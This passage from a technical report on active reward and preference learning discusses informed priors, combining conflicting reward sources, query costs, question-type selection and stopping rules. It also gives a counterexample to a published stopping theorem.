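P(draft | r) ∝ exp(β · expected true reward, in training, of the behaviour the draft produces)

The learner inverts this with Bayes' rule. A candidate for the true reward function is plausible if Alice's draft leads to behaviour in the training environment that is good according to that candidate. Many candidates pass this test, including some with a heavy penalty for overnight flights, so the learner remains uncertain about the weight on overnight flights. If it had taken the draft literally, it would have been certain that the weight was zero.

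Mindermann and colleagues' active version starts from a uniform prior and gathers evidence through queries. Each query offers a small set of reward functions, and the learner treats the user's pick as a new draft of the reward function. A small set can make the user choose between two imperfect behaviours, which reveals a preference that a free choice of the best function would never show. In simulation, a free choice revealed more on the first query, but after as few as five queries, small sets led to better behaviour in new environments than repeated free choices.

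The method learns nothing about features that are absent from the training environment. It can also become confident in the wrong answer. When the true reward included interactions between features but the learner assumed a plain weighted sum, its uncertainty became low while its behaviour in new environments stayed poor. All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the learner knew exactly how reliable they were.

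### Sources that conflict

A designer may have two conflicting sources for a prior. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants the shortest flight but whose past choices favour cheap ones. With weights on dollars and hours, in that order, her statement suggests (−1, −9) and her history suggests (−9, −1). The available flights take 9 hours for $1, 5 hours for $2, 2 hours for $6, and 1 hour for $9.

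The standard approach multiplies the likelihoods of the two sources. If each source reports the true weights with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, and the prior is flat, the result is a Gaussian centred on (−5, −5) with a standard deviation of 0.71. Under those mean weights, the best flight is the $2 one, which neither source favours. The width of the Gaussian does not depend on how far apart the sources are, so the learner is as confident as if they had agreed. The Gaussian also gives almost no probability to either of the original weight vectors, since each weight in them lies more than five standard deviations from the centre. A learner that starts from this distribution will therefore have little reason to ask whether Alice wants the cheapest flight or the shortest.

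Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the combined distribution to be broader when the sources conflict, and they set out four requirements:

- It should include every reward function that takes each weight from one source or the other, in case each source is wrong about different features.
- It should include intermediate trade-offs, which they consider especially important for active learning.
- Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, so should the combination. A household robot whose sources both favour washing dishes with soap then need not ask about soap.
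- The behaviours that the two sources favour should be about equally probable.

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) simulates one agent for each of the two sources, mixes their trajectories in random proportions, and infers a single reward function that would explain the mixture. Repeating this gives a distribution over reward functions. A variant, MIRD-IF, simulates an agent for every feature-by-feature combination of the sources.

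| Method | Includes feature-by-feature combinations | Includes intermediate trade-offs | Keeps behaviour the sources agree on | Balances the two behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the two reward functions | No | No | If they agree on all behaviour | No |
| Gaussian | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MIRD | No | No | Yes, feature by feature | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Yes | Yes | Only if all combinations agree too | Yes |

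The Gaussian passes the first two tests only because its density is never exactly zero. In the flight example, it gives negligible probability to either source's weights.

No method meets all the requirements, because a distribution that relies on agreement between the sources cannot also allow for errors they share. Suppose one source strongly favours cake, the other strongly favours toast, and both mildly favour pasta. Under MIRD, every reward function in the distribution leads to cake or toast, so no answer could lead the learner to make pasta. MIRD-IF includes functions that favour pasta, but leaves more uncertainty to resolve. MIRD-IF therefore looks like the better starting point for a learner that can ask questions. However, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the methods only on how cautiously an agent acts in a toy kitchen, and left active learning to future work.

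### A language model's guess

Language models are an easy source of general knowledge about what people care about. Merker and colleagues use a prior that keeps the weights of irrelevant features near zero. To find those features, they describe the task to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, ask it ten times whether each feature is relevant, and take the majority answer. For each irrelevant feature's weight, they set the prior's precision (one divided by the variance) to the share of "irrelevant" votes multiplied by the median precision of the weights learned well from the demonstrations.

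This rule distinguishes only slightly between a close vote and a unanimous one. The standard deviation is only 29 per cent larger with six votes out of ten than with all ten. Votes from one model may also share a mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The model is prompted to judge what a "typical human" would consider necessary for the task and to answer "irrelevant" when in doubt. The prior therefore suits typical users best and can wrongly exclude a feature that matters only to some.

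### Correcting a prior feature by feature

The language model's votes are one part of a method for repairing a prior learned from demonstrations. A person who teaches a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but ignore how close it passes to someone. The demonstrations then contain a false signal about distance, and the standard learner uses its first questions to correct it.

Merker and colleagues first fit a Gaussian to the belief learned from the demonstrations. Their earlier method uses statistical patterns in the demonstrations to identify what they call underspecified features, which are relevant features that the user taught badly. The learner then edits the Gaussian one block at a time and drops all correlations between blocks.

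| Features | Prior mean | Prior precision |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | As fitted | As fitted |
| Underspecified | 0 | 0 (a flat prior) |
| Irrelevant | 0 | Share of "irrelevant" votes × median precision of the well-taught weights |

They tested this prior on two simulated tasks. In one, a robot arm carried a kitchen utensil past a stove, and in the other it carried a cup of coffee past a laptop. Each task had four relevant features and four irrelevant ones, such as the distance to a banana. A simulated user gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of the relevant features, then answered comparisons using all the true weights. Ignoring each relevant feature and each pair in turn gave 20 configurations across the two tasks, and each was run with five random seeds. The score was the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learner ranked highest, scaled by the range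 of rewards in the test set.

The informed prior scored 13.0 per cent higher than the standard method after 5 queries and 11.3 per cent higher after 10, averaged over all configurations. The largest gap was 30.8 per cent, after 4 queries in the stove task, when the demonstrations reflected neither the distance to a person nor whether the utensil pointed at that person.

Two of the comparison methods help explain the gain. One only concentrated the irrelevant weights near zero. It beat the standard method but not the full informed prior, so much of the benefit came from removing the false signal on underspecified features. The other kept the original belief but chose questions for what they would reveal about the underspecified weights. It also learned more slowly than the informed prior, which suggests that asking about the right features is not enough if the learner starts with a wrong belief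 about them.

The third used the fitted Gaussian without edits and did worse than the standard method. It kept all the errors in the demonstrations and added approximation error, because a Gaussian captures only the means, variances and correlations of a belief. The original belief lies inside the unit ball and can be skewed or concentrated at the ball's edge, and the Gaussian loses this detail. The informed prior starts from the same Gaussian, so its edits must have more than made up for the approximation error.

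The edits can also discard useful information. In the coffee task, the method sometimes flagged a feature as underspecified when the user had taught it well. The learner then reset the mean of that feature's weight to zero and performed worse than a version that knew the true grouping, until the answers had replaced the lost information. If the demonstrations had narrowed a weight's standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.1, resetting it to 0.5 would discard log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A comparison yields at most one bit, so the learner would need at least three questions to recover that information, and probably many more.

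### The test with people

Merker and colleagues then ran the coffee task with 12 people. Each person used the standard prior and the informed prior, each with and without an explanation that named the underspecified feature and asked them to focus on it. In each of the four conditions, they answered ten queries about a robot that had not learned to keep away from the laptop and ten about one that had not learned to keep away from a person.

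The informed prior significantly improved the reward score after ten queries (F(1,11) = 126.68, p < 0.001), and so did the explanation (F(1,11) = 71.92, p < 0.001). Each helped by about the same amount alone, but together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects, a significant interaction (F(1,11) = 15.33, p = 0.002). The explanation also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload, but the prior had no measurable effect on either.

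The researchers gave the informed prior the true grouping of features, so these results show what it can do when the grouping is right. They also told participants which four objectives to pursue, so the learner had to recover an assigned reward rather than each person's own taste. The large effect was consistent across people, but every participant started from the same simulated demonstrations, generated with a single random seed, so the study can't show whether the effect would hold for other demonstrations.

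The explanations worked better with people than in simulation. In simulation, the standard method performed worse with an explanation than without one, because answers about one feature give no information about how to balance it against the others. The difference may be because simulated users answered just as reliably without an explanation, while real people found it easier to compare trajectories when they knew what to look for.

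### When an informed prior saves questions

The booking example gives a rough estimate of how many extra answers a learner needs when its prior is wrong. Each answer changes the odds by a factor of nine, so a learner that starts at even odds needs one true answer to book the right ticket. If it starts with a probability of 0.95 on the wrong preference, it needs two, and at 0.99 it needs three. These counts assume that the learner asks, but a one-step learner with either of those priors would not. If the prior is right, the learner saves the one question it would otherwise have asked.

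An informed prior can help more when there are many weights to learn and few questions to ask, as in the robot tasks, where one demonstration replaced 10 to 25 comparisons. Its advantage should shrink as answers accumulate. It also matters less when the available comparisons can easily correct what the demonstrations got wrong. Merker and colleagues ran their method on a real arm that carried a knife through a kitchen with a cat on the counter. When the demonstrations had ignored where the knife pointed, the standard method produced much the same motions as the informed prior after ten queries, because the knife's direction varied widely across the available trajectories. When the demonstrations had ignored the distance to the cat, the standard method still carried the knife much closer to the cat than the informed prior did. Fewer trajectories stayed clear of both the cat and the stove,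 so the robot had fewer comparisons from which to learn to balance the two.

A learner needs more questions when its prior is confident in the wrong place, as with the three poor demonstrations on the robot arm or the Gaussian that averaged two conflicting sources. Merker and colleagues achieved much of their improvement by making the learner less certain about particular weights. When a designer cannot tell which parts of a source to trust, a prior that is somewhat too wide usually does less harm in these linear models than one that is too narrow. The wide prior leads to extra questions, whereas a narrow prior around the wrong value can stop the learner from asking them.

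## What does a question cost, and how does the cost change what is asked?

How much an extra question matters depends on what it costs. The cost usually stands for the user's time or mental effort. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues also suggest assigning a higher cost to a question when the user has already seen many similar ones. The cost can also be financial. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) give the example of a clinical trial, where measuring how well a treatment worked requires expensive medical tests. They add that keeping a person on call to answer immediately is itself costly.

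Delay is another cost. Bıyık and Sadigh designed their learner to generate queries in batches because computing each good query takes time. The user waits less but may have to answer more queries, because the learner chooses each batch before seeing any of the answers to it.

Designers also differ in what they let the cost depend on. Krueger and colleagues give every observation the same cost. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (2023) assigns a cost a to asking whether a single example is acceptable and a cost b to asking which of two examples is better. Setting a = b makes the two types interchangeable, while an infinite a makes the learner put comparisons first. Krueger and colleagues also suggest letting a person set the cost as the work goes on, which would allow her to raise it when she is busy.

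Bıyık and colleagues tested a cost that varies from query to query:

c = ε − |ψᵢ| + max |ψⱼ|

Here ψᵢ is the largest feature difference between the two options, and the maximum is taken over the other features. The cost is ε − 0.8 if the differences are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and ε if they are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The learner therefore tends to choose pairs that differ mainly in one feature, which may be easier to interpret. The constant ε, which Bıyık and colleagues tuned on simulated users, adds the same amount to every cost, so it affects only when the learner stops.

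### Subtract, divide or cap

Suppose question A would yield 0.9 bits and take the user 3 seconds, while question B would yield 0.4 bits and take 1 second. A learner that divides benefit by cost gets 0.3 bits per second for A and 0.4 for B, so it asks B. A learner that subtracts cost from benefit must first convert seconds into bits. At a rate of λ bits per second, A scores 0.9 − 3λ and B scores 0.4 − λ, so it asks A if λ is below 0.25.

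| Price of a second (bits) | Score of A | Score of B | What the learner asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | Either |
| 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.05 | B |
| 0.45 | −0.45 | −0.05 | Nothing |

A question's score after subtraction is positive exactly when its ratio is greater than λ. The learner can therefore rank questions by their ratios without setting λ, but it still needs λ or a cap to determine when to stop.

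The two methods can choose different questions because dividing accounts for what else the user could answer in the time saved. When 0.1 is subtracted per second, A scores twice as much as B. But three questions like B would take the same 3 seconds as A and, if each yielded 0.4 bits, would together score 0.9 to A's 0.6. Dividing makes sense when the learner has a fixed amount of time and plenty of similar questions to fill it. Subtracting is better if B is the only good short question left, or if the user can leave early and do something useful.

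Dividing information by cost also makes the ranking sensitive to fixed overheads. If each question takes an extra second to load, A yields 0.225 bits per second and B yields 0.2, so the learner switches to A. If the cost is subtracted instead, the extra second lowers both scores by λ and the ranking stays the same.

The third option is to cap the total cost and get as much information as possible within the cap, as in the robot studies that gave each learner 10 or 15 queries. A cap on the number of questions treats them all as equally costly, so the learner asks A. With a cap of 2 seconds, only B fits. With a cap of 3 seconds, the learner compares A with three shorter questions, whose answers may repeat some of the same information. If those three yielded 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 bits, A would be the better use of the time.

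### What a bit is worth

Information theory does not determine the price λ. A designer who subtracts seconds from bits has to decide how many bits a second is worth, but few users or designers have any sense of what a bit of information about reward weights is worth to them. The interpretability cost above has the same problem, because subtracting feature differences from bits sets an exchange rate of one bit per unit of feature difference.

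No single rate of utility per bit is right even within one interview, because the value of a bit depends on the decision. In the booking example, dividing the value of information by the information gain gives 7.5 units of utility per bit at p = 0.5, 4.4 at p = 0.7, 2.8 at p = 0.8 and zero at p = 0.9. A query cost of 0.5 bits would stop the learner from asking at p = 0.7, where the answer is worth 2 units. Lowering the cost to 0.2 bits would make it ask at p = 0.9, where the answer is worth nothing.

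Value of information measures a question's benefit in units of utility, so the designer needs only an exchange rate between effort and utility. Suppose a wrong booking wastes 100 minutes of the user's time. A right booking is worth 10 units, so each unit is worth 10 minutes, and a question that takes 10 seconds has a query cost of about 0.017 units. The one-step learner then asks whenever p is between about 0.102 and 0.898, which is nearly the whole range in which an answer can change the booking. The user could check or correct this exchange rate, which she could hardly do for a query cost in bits.

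### Difficulty inside the acquisition rule

Some acquisition rules already account for how hard a question is to answer, without a separate query cost. Volume removal instead favors hard questions. Bıyık and colleagues proved that it gives its highest possible score to a question whose options are identical.

Let a question have K options, and let P_k be the learner's predicted probability that the user picks option k. In the version that averages over answers, the score is

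Σ P_k(1 − P_k) = 1 − Σ P_k²

The probabilities sum to one, so the sum of their squares is smallest when each is 1/K, and the score cannot exceed 1 − 1/K. If all the options are the same trajectory, the response model gives each a probability of 1/K whatever the user's weights, so the question gets the maximum score even though the answer gives no information about those weights. With two identical options, that score is 0.5.

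Volume removal still works fairly well in practice, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to imperfect search. The software that looks for the highest-scoring question often gets stuck at a lower peak, where the options differ.

Information gain avoids the problem by subtracting the user's own uncertainty from the learner's. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, when every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the user's favourite. Volume removal can lead it to ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. To put numbers on the example, suppose the reward falls by 1 for each metre per second away from the favourite speed, and β is 1. Volume removal gives this question the same score as a choice between 2.5 and 7.5, because the learner expects either answer with probability 0.5 in both cases. But users would answer the first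 question almost at random, so its information gain is only 0.007 bits. Most users can answer the second with confidence, so it gains 0.74 bits.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, expect a similar benefit from a different rule. They show the user paths that differ greatly in quality under the candidate weights, so the user should find them easy to tell apart.

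Bıyık and colleagues tested whether people notice the difference. They recruited 15 participants for two simulated tasks, driving and tossing an object into a basket, and 12 for a task with a physical Fetch robot arm. Participants first ranked the features, to encourage consistent answers. In each task they then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced which question. After each question, they rated its ease on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart.

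Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). Volume removal also produced more pairs that they could not tell apart, though the difference was significant only in driving and tossing, not on the physical Fetch arm. In the two simulated tasks, participants preferred the final motion learned through information gain (p < 0.05). This comparison excluded the Fetch arm because computing the best motion took too long.

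These studies compare information gain only with volume removal, which is a weak baseline for judging how easy questions are to answer. In the simulations, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did. Much of its advantage over volume removal in ease of answering may therefore come from avoiding the near-ties that volume removal selects.

A designer can also make hard questions easier to answer by letting the user say "about equal". Bıyík and colleagues set δ, the smallest difference a user can perceive, to 1. In their model, a user then answers "about equal" 46 per cent of the time when the options are equally good, and 10 per cent of the time when their rewards differ by 3. Offering this answer consistently reduced wrong answers in simulation. It also fixes the flaw in volume removal, because a question comparing identical options no longer gets the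 top score.

Information gain accounts for a question's difficulty only when the response model predicts that difficulty will make answers less reliable. If a user can answer correctly but must first watch two long videos, the rule doesn't penalise the question, so the designer has to add a separate penalty for that effort.

### Answering time as a cost and as evidence

Near-ties also take longer to answer. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of decision-making in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two bounds, one for each option. The average speed of accumulation is the reward difference x. With bounds at +½ and −½, the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which is the logistic response model again. The expected answering time is

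tanh(x/2) / (2x)

In the model, a comparison takes less time when the options differ more in value: 0.25 units for a tie, 0.19 for a difference of 2 and 0.10 for a difference of 5. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) also assumes that a larger difference in value makes a comparison quicker and less demanding.

Penalizing response time therefore strengthens the preference for easy questions that information gain already produces, because a near-tie yields less information and takes longer to answer. Adding a separate penalty for difficulty risks counting the same hesitation twice.

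A slow answer is also evidence that the user found the options about equally good. In experiments on image preferences, the method in *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025), which uses answering times as well as choices, significantly outperformed methods that use choices alone. In the drift-diffusion model, answering times can help separate a careful user with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences. Doubling the distance to the bounds and halving the reward difference leaves the choice probabilities unchanged but makes the expected answering time four times as long.

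### Choosing between types of question

In *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022), a robot chooses among four types of query. It can ask the user to demonstrate a motion, correct one, choose between two, or rate one as good or bad. At each step, it finds the most informative query of each type and divides that query's information gain by the logarithm of the type's cost.

| Type of interaction | Assumed cost | Information needed to match a good-or-bad rating, dividing by the cost | The same, dividing by the log of the cost |
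|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 20 | 4 times as much | 1.9 times as much |
| Correction | 15 | 3 times as much | 1.7 times as much |
| Comparison | 10 | 2 times as much | 1.4 times as much |
| Good-or-bad rating | 5 | The same | The same |

Dividing by the logarithm of the cost penalizes high-cost interactions relatively less than dividing by the cost itself. If a comparison yields 0.8 bits and a rating 0.5, dividing by the cost favours the rating, but dividing by its logarithm favours the comparison. The logarithm also makes the choice depend on the units of cost. Multiplying all four costs by 60, to convert minutes to seconds, lowers the factor for a demonstration from 1.9 to 1.2. A cost of exactly 1 would make the learner divide by zero, because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

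Fitzgerald and colleagues ran INQUIRE for 20 queries on simulated problems. When all query types cost the same, it selected one demonstration and then mostly comparisons. In the one problem that did not allow demonstrations, it selected corrections for the first 14 to 18 queries and then comparisons. With the assumed costs, it selected more good-or-bad ratings, at the start of one problem, in the middle of another and throughout a third. Averaged over all problems, INQUIRE had a better trade-off between cost and error than learners that used a single query type or a learner that always took three demonstrations before its comparisons.

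The simulated teacher always gave the best answer it could, and the learner assumed that answers to every type of question were equally reliable. Real people make different mistakes with different types of question. An imperfect demonstration may still be roughly right, whereas a mistaken good-or-bad rating conveys the opposite of what the user meant. Since the costs shifted the learner towards these ratings, the simulations may overstate the savings. Fitzgerald and colleagues offered the costs as an example of what a designer might choose and did not measure them.

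### Paying to see a reward

Krueger and colleagues study an agent that, at each step, chooses an action and decides whether to observe the resulting reward at a query cost c. The agent receives the reward whether or not it observes it, and its goal is to maximize total reward minus total query cost. Reward and query cost are in the same units, so no conversion from bits is needed.

In the simplest version, the agent chooses repeatedly among several options with unknown average rewards, a problem known as a multi-armed bandit. A rough calculation shows how the cost changes it. Suppose two options differ by Δ in average reward. Telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit, observing is free and each trial of the worse option loses only Δ, so the total loss is about 1/Δ. With paid observations, it is about c/Δ². Never telling them apart loses about nΔ over n rounds.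 The hardest gap is the one at which the two losses are equal, which gives

- a loss of about n^(1/2) in an ordinary bandit
- a loss of about c^(1/3) · n^(2/3) when the agent pays for observations.

Krueger and colleagues report these worst-case growth rates in n. Over 10,000 rounds with c = 1, and ignoring constants, the losses are 100 and 464. Multiplying the cost per observation by eight only doubles the loss, because the agent then makes fewer observations.

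The best strategy is to observe for a while and then stop for good, because after a round without an observation the agent knows no more than before and has less time left to use anything it learns. The agent can't decide when to stop from the value of the next observation alone, since one more data point rarely changes which option looks best. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many observations in a row it would take to change the agent's choice. The agent observes if the total cost of those observations is below a set multiple of the loss it expects from committing now. With query costs of 2 and 50 over 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat the other methods, but it was more robust to the change in cost.

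They also tested agents that move through a series of states. One of their formulas sets the number of paid observations in each state to

k · (episodes left) · (value of information) / c

where k controls how eager the agent is to ask. All else equal, a tenfold cost cuts the observations to a tenth. In an environment where every route passed through most of the states, agents using this approach did better than the alternatives, because they didn't pay to learn about rewards that could not affect their route. On a plain chain of ten states, they paid for too many observations and did worse than agents that simulated several querying strategies in advance.

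When the query cost was high, an agent that never asked did remarkably well on the chain. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the task and the agent's optimistic prior explain this. They caution that these small experiments are not a rigorous test of the algorithms.

### Measured time and effort

In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how long people take to answer different types of questions. Crowdworkers either picked the most positive word from a list and labelled it positive or negative, or ranked the whole list and marked where the positive words ended. After attention checks, the researchers had data from 83 people for picking and 63 for ranking. Average times rose roughly linearly with the number of words, by 0.63 seconds per extra word for picking and 4.41 seconds for ranking, although individual times varied widely.

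They also ran learners with simulated annotators, based on human ratings of words, and counted the questions each learner needed to classify 75 per cent of words correctly. Multiplying this count by the time per question gives the total time.

| Question | Seconds per question | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
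| Rank four words and mark the boundary | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs by far the fewest questions, but picking takes slightly less time overall. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore choose the question type and list length by information gain per second. With the measured times, the best question was to rank ten words, the longest list they considered. This cut the total time by more than 57 per cent compared with actively chosen labels. For picking, the best list had three words. With a different set of answering times, the best question overall became picking one of two words, so the result depends heavily on the measured times.

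*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) found that mental load and ease of use differ significantly between types of interaction. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) likewise notes that richer feedback speeds up learning but takes more mental effort. These findings support assigning different costs to different types, as INQUIRE does, but not the specific costs it uses. INQUIRE sets the cost of a comparison at twice that of a good-or-bad rating. In the word task, however, picking one of two words and labelling it would take about 5.3 seconds, only 1.2 times as long as labelling one word.

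Answer times from a word task don't apply to robots, because users have to watch the robot move. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis how an assistive robot should behave while it fetched objects in a kitchen. Participants watched videos and gave their preferences in three ways, of which comparing pairs of videos was by far the slowest. They averaged 41 comparisons within a 30-minute limit, or about 44 seconds each, ten times as long as labelling a word. At that pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken nearly two hours. An active learner would not ask about every pair, but Shankar and colleagues did not test one.

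Of the other two methods, the questionnaire was faster, taking 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, compared with 6 minutes 16 seconds for describing preferences freely in speech or text. Yet participants rated the free description as less mentally and physically demanding. The better choice therefore depends on whether a designer measures query cost in time or in those two kinds of demand.

The cost of a question can also depend on what came before it. One participant gave the free description immediately after making the video comparisons, and was so tired that their ratings alone raised the average effort and frustration for the description above those for the questionnaire. A constant cost per question doesn't account for this kind of fatigue, so a learner that assumes one will tend to underestimate the cost of questions late in a long session.

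## When should the learner stop asking?

Once the designer has set a query cost, the learner needs a stopping rule that uses it. Six kinds are in use or have been proposed, and the prior and the cost play a different role in each.

| Rule | The learner stops when | What the prior does | What the cost does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | It has asked N questions | Affects which questions it asks, but not how many | Guides the designer's choice of N |
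| Uncertainty threshold | The entropy of its belief about w is below a limit | Sets the starting entropy | Guides the choice of limit |
| Expected-loss threshold | The utility it expects to lose by acting now is below a limit | Sets the starting loss | Guides the choice of limit |
| Net information gain | No question gains more bits than it costs | Predicts the answers and the gain | Lowers each question's score, in bits |
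| Net value of information | No question improves the decision by more than it costs | Predicts the answers and sets the current decision | Lowers each question's score, in utility |
| Full planning | No plan for further questions is worth its expected cost | Supplies the belief from which the plan starts | Counts against every question the plan may ask |

### Budgets and thresholds

With a fixed budget of questions, methods are easy to compare and users know how long the session will last. Bıyık and colleagues used a budget of 15 questions per method in their 2019 user studies, although they also proposed a stopping rule in the same paper. But under a fixed budget, a user whose wishes are clear after three answers has to answer as many questions as one whose wishes are still unclear after 15.

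An uncertainty threshold adapts to the user, but it also counts uncertainty that doesn't affect the decision. If the airline assigns the seats, a flight-booking learner with this rule keeps asking whether the user prefers window or aisle until it is sure, even though it cannot choose the seat. With continuous weights, the entropy also depends on the units. Switching a distance feature from metres to centimetres divides its weight by 100 and lowers the entropy by 6.6 bits, which could take the learner below the threshold before it has asked anything.

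Chajewska and colleagues put the threshold on the decision instead. Their medical program stops when

E[ U(best strategy for u) − U(recommended strategy) ]

falls below a limit. Here u is a possible utility function for the patient, U measures each strategy by that function, and E averages over the program's current belief. The program estimates the average by drawing sample utility functions, finding the best strategy for each, and recording how much a patient with those utilities would lose by following the recommendation.

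A tighter limit raised the average number of questions from 2.3–3.9 to 5.9–9.0, depending on the mother's age. It cut the average loss from 0.01–0.04 to 0.001–0.015, and the worst loss from 0.28 to 0.087. On average, then, at least two extra questions saved at most about 0.04 units of utility. At a query cost of 0.02 or more, the average saving would not have exceeded the cost of the extra questions, although a cautious designer might still want them to reduce the worst loss.

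The limit also does not depend on what the next question can achieve. If a user answers at random, the learner's belief does not change, so a learner that starts above the limit never stops. Something similar happens in Bayesian optimisation, which searches for the best setting of an expensive process, such as training a neural network, by testing one setting at a time. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared rules for ending such a search. The search often ran to the maximum of 200 tests under two rules that end it only when the estimated remaining loss is small.

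### The rules in the booking example

The two net-value rules compare the benefit of the next question with its cost, and some language-model assistants use the same comparison to decide whether to ask for clarification. The booking example shows how the net-value rules differ from the others. Suppose the learner starts at p = 0.5, each question costs 0.5, and the learner can repeat the question "time or money?" any number of times. We assume that the user's errors are independent, so a mistake in one answer doesn't change the chance of a mistake in the next.

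With only two types of user, every rule except the fixed budget has the learner stop once its belief in one type reaches a certain level. A lead of one answer raises its belief in the favoured type to 0.9, a lead of two to 0.988, and a lead of three to 0.999.

| Rule | Average number of questions | Right bookings | Value minus query costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 0 | 50% | 5.00 |
| Fixed budget of three questions | 3 | 97.2% | 8.22 |
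| Entropy below 0.1 bits | 2.44 | 98.8% | 8.66 |
| Expected loss below 0.5 | 2.44 | 98.8% | 8.66 |
| Expected loss below 0.1 | 3.74 | 99.9% | 8.12 |
| Net information gain, at 0.5 bits per question | 1 | 90% | 8.50 |
| Net value of information | 1 | 90% | 8.50 |
| Full planning | 2.44 | 98.8% | 8.66 |

Two of the threshold rules do as well as full planning, but only because their limits happen to suit this query cost. With a limit of 0.1 on the expected loss, the learner does worse than it would by asking just one question. The net-value rules don't depend on a well-suited limit, but both stop too early here.

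### The proof for net information gain

Bıyık and colleagues offered a proof that a learner using net information gain never stops too early. Their Theorem 3 states that a learner using information gain should stop if and only if the best available question has a negative net gain. The proof has four steps and applies to any list of further questions Q₁, …, Q_k, with answers q₁, …, q_k and costs c₁, …, c_k.

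1. By the chain rule, the information in all the answers is I(w; q₁) + I(w; q₂ | q₁) + … , where each term is the gain from one answer given the earlier ones.
2. Each term is no larger than the gain from asking that question now, so I(w; q₂ | q₁) ≤ I(w; q₂). This is the property of diminishing returns. The user's answer depends only on w and chance, so hearing q₁ leaves the noise in q₂ unchanged. On average, it can only make q₂ more predictable.
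3. The net gain of the whole list is therefore at most the sum of I(w; qᵢ) − cᵢ over its questions.
4. Each of these differences is at most r, the net gain of the best question available now. The list as a whole nets at most k·r, which is negative if r is negative.

The other half of the theorem is simpler. If r is zero or more, asking the best question loses nothing in expectation.

The weak point is step 2, which compares averages. The term I(w; q₂ | q₁) averages over the possible answers to Q₁, with the same Q₂ following each. The proof therefore covers only lists of questions fixed in advance, not an active learner, which chooses Q₂ after hearing q₁. Bıyık and colleagues repeated the theorem and its proof in a 2020 paper, where they also noted that information gain lacks the adaptive form of diminishing returns.

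### A counterexample

The following counterexample is original to this report. The user's preferences consist of a hidden switch s, which equals 1 with probability 0.35, and two fair bits, x₀ and x₁. Query A reveals s. Query B₀ reveals x₀ if s = 0 and returns "no" otherwise, while query B₁ reveals x₁ if s = 1 and returns "no" otherwise. For instance, s could be 0 for a work trip and 1 for a pleasure trip, and B₀ could ask, "Is this a work trip on which you need a desk?" The user makes no errors, and each query costs 0.94 bits.

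| Plan | Information gain (bits) | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.934 | 0.94 | −0.006 |
| B₀ | 0.910 | 0.94 | −0.030 |
| B₁ | 0.669 | 0.94 | −0.271 |
| A, then B₀ whatever the answer | 1.584 | 1.88 | −0.296 |
| A, then whichever B is relevant | 1.934 | 1.88 | +0.054 |

Each question on its own has a negative net gain, so the rule tells the learner to stop. But asking A and then the relevant follow-up has a positive net gain. Once the learner knows that s = 0, B₀ yields a full bit, up from 0.910 bits at the start, while if s = 1 it yields nothing. The average of the two cases is 0.65 bits, as step 2 requires, but an adaptive learner never asks B₀ when s = 1.

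The effect is small here and appears only at costs between 0.934 and 0.967 bits. It grows if more depends on the switch. If each position had ten fair bits behind it instead of one, with a separate question for each bit, the learner would forgo 0.59 bits by stopping. But at a cost of one bit or more, stopping at once is always right, because the learner never gains more than one bit from a question with two possible answers.

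The booking example is also a counterexample, so the flaw does not depend on an artificial set of questions. At p = 0.9, a question gains 0.21 bits, so at a cost of 0.25 bits the learner should stop under the rule. But if it asks anyway, and asks again only if the answer is "money", its expected gain is 0.307 bits, which exceeds its expected cost of 0.295 bits.

### Looking ahead in the booking example

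The same plan shows what the learner misses when it measures value of information only one step ahead. At p = 0.9, the learner expects 9 if it books at once. A question costs 0.5 and has a one-step value of zero.

- With probability 0.82 the user says "time". The learner's belief rises to 0.988, and it books the fast ticket.
- With probability 0.18 the user says "money". The belief falls to 0.5, where a second question is worth 4, so the learner asks again and follows the second answer.

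This plan leads to the right booking 97.2 per cent of the time, which is worth 9.72. The learner asks 1.18 questions on average, at a cost of 0.59. The net value is 9.13, or 0.13 more than booking immediately. If the learner can keep asking after further surprises, the gain rises to 0.16.

Most of the saving comes from asking the second question only when the first answer is a surprise. A learner that always asked both questions would make the same bookings, but its questions would cost 1.00, leaving a net value of 8.72. At a cost of 0.3 per question, even always asking both has a net value of 9.12, which is higher than that of booking at once, although each question alone is worth nothing. The value of information therefore lacks diminishing returns even for lists of questions fixed in advance, and a version of Theorem 3 for the value of information would fail sooner than the original.

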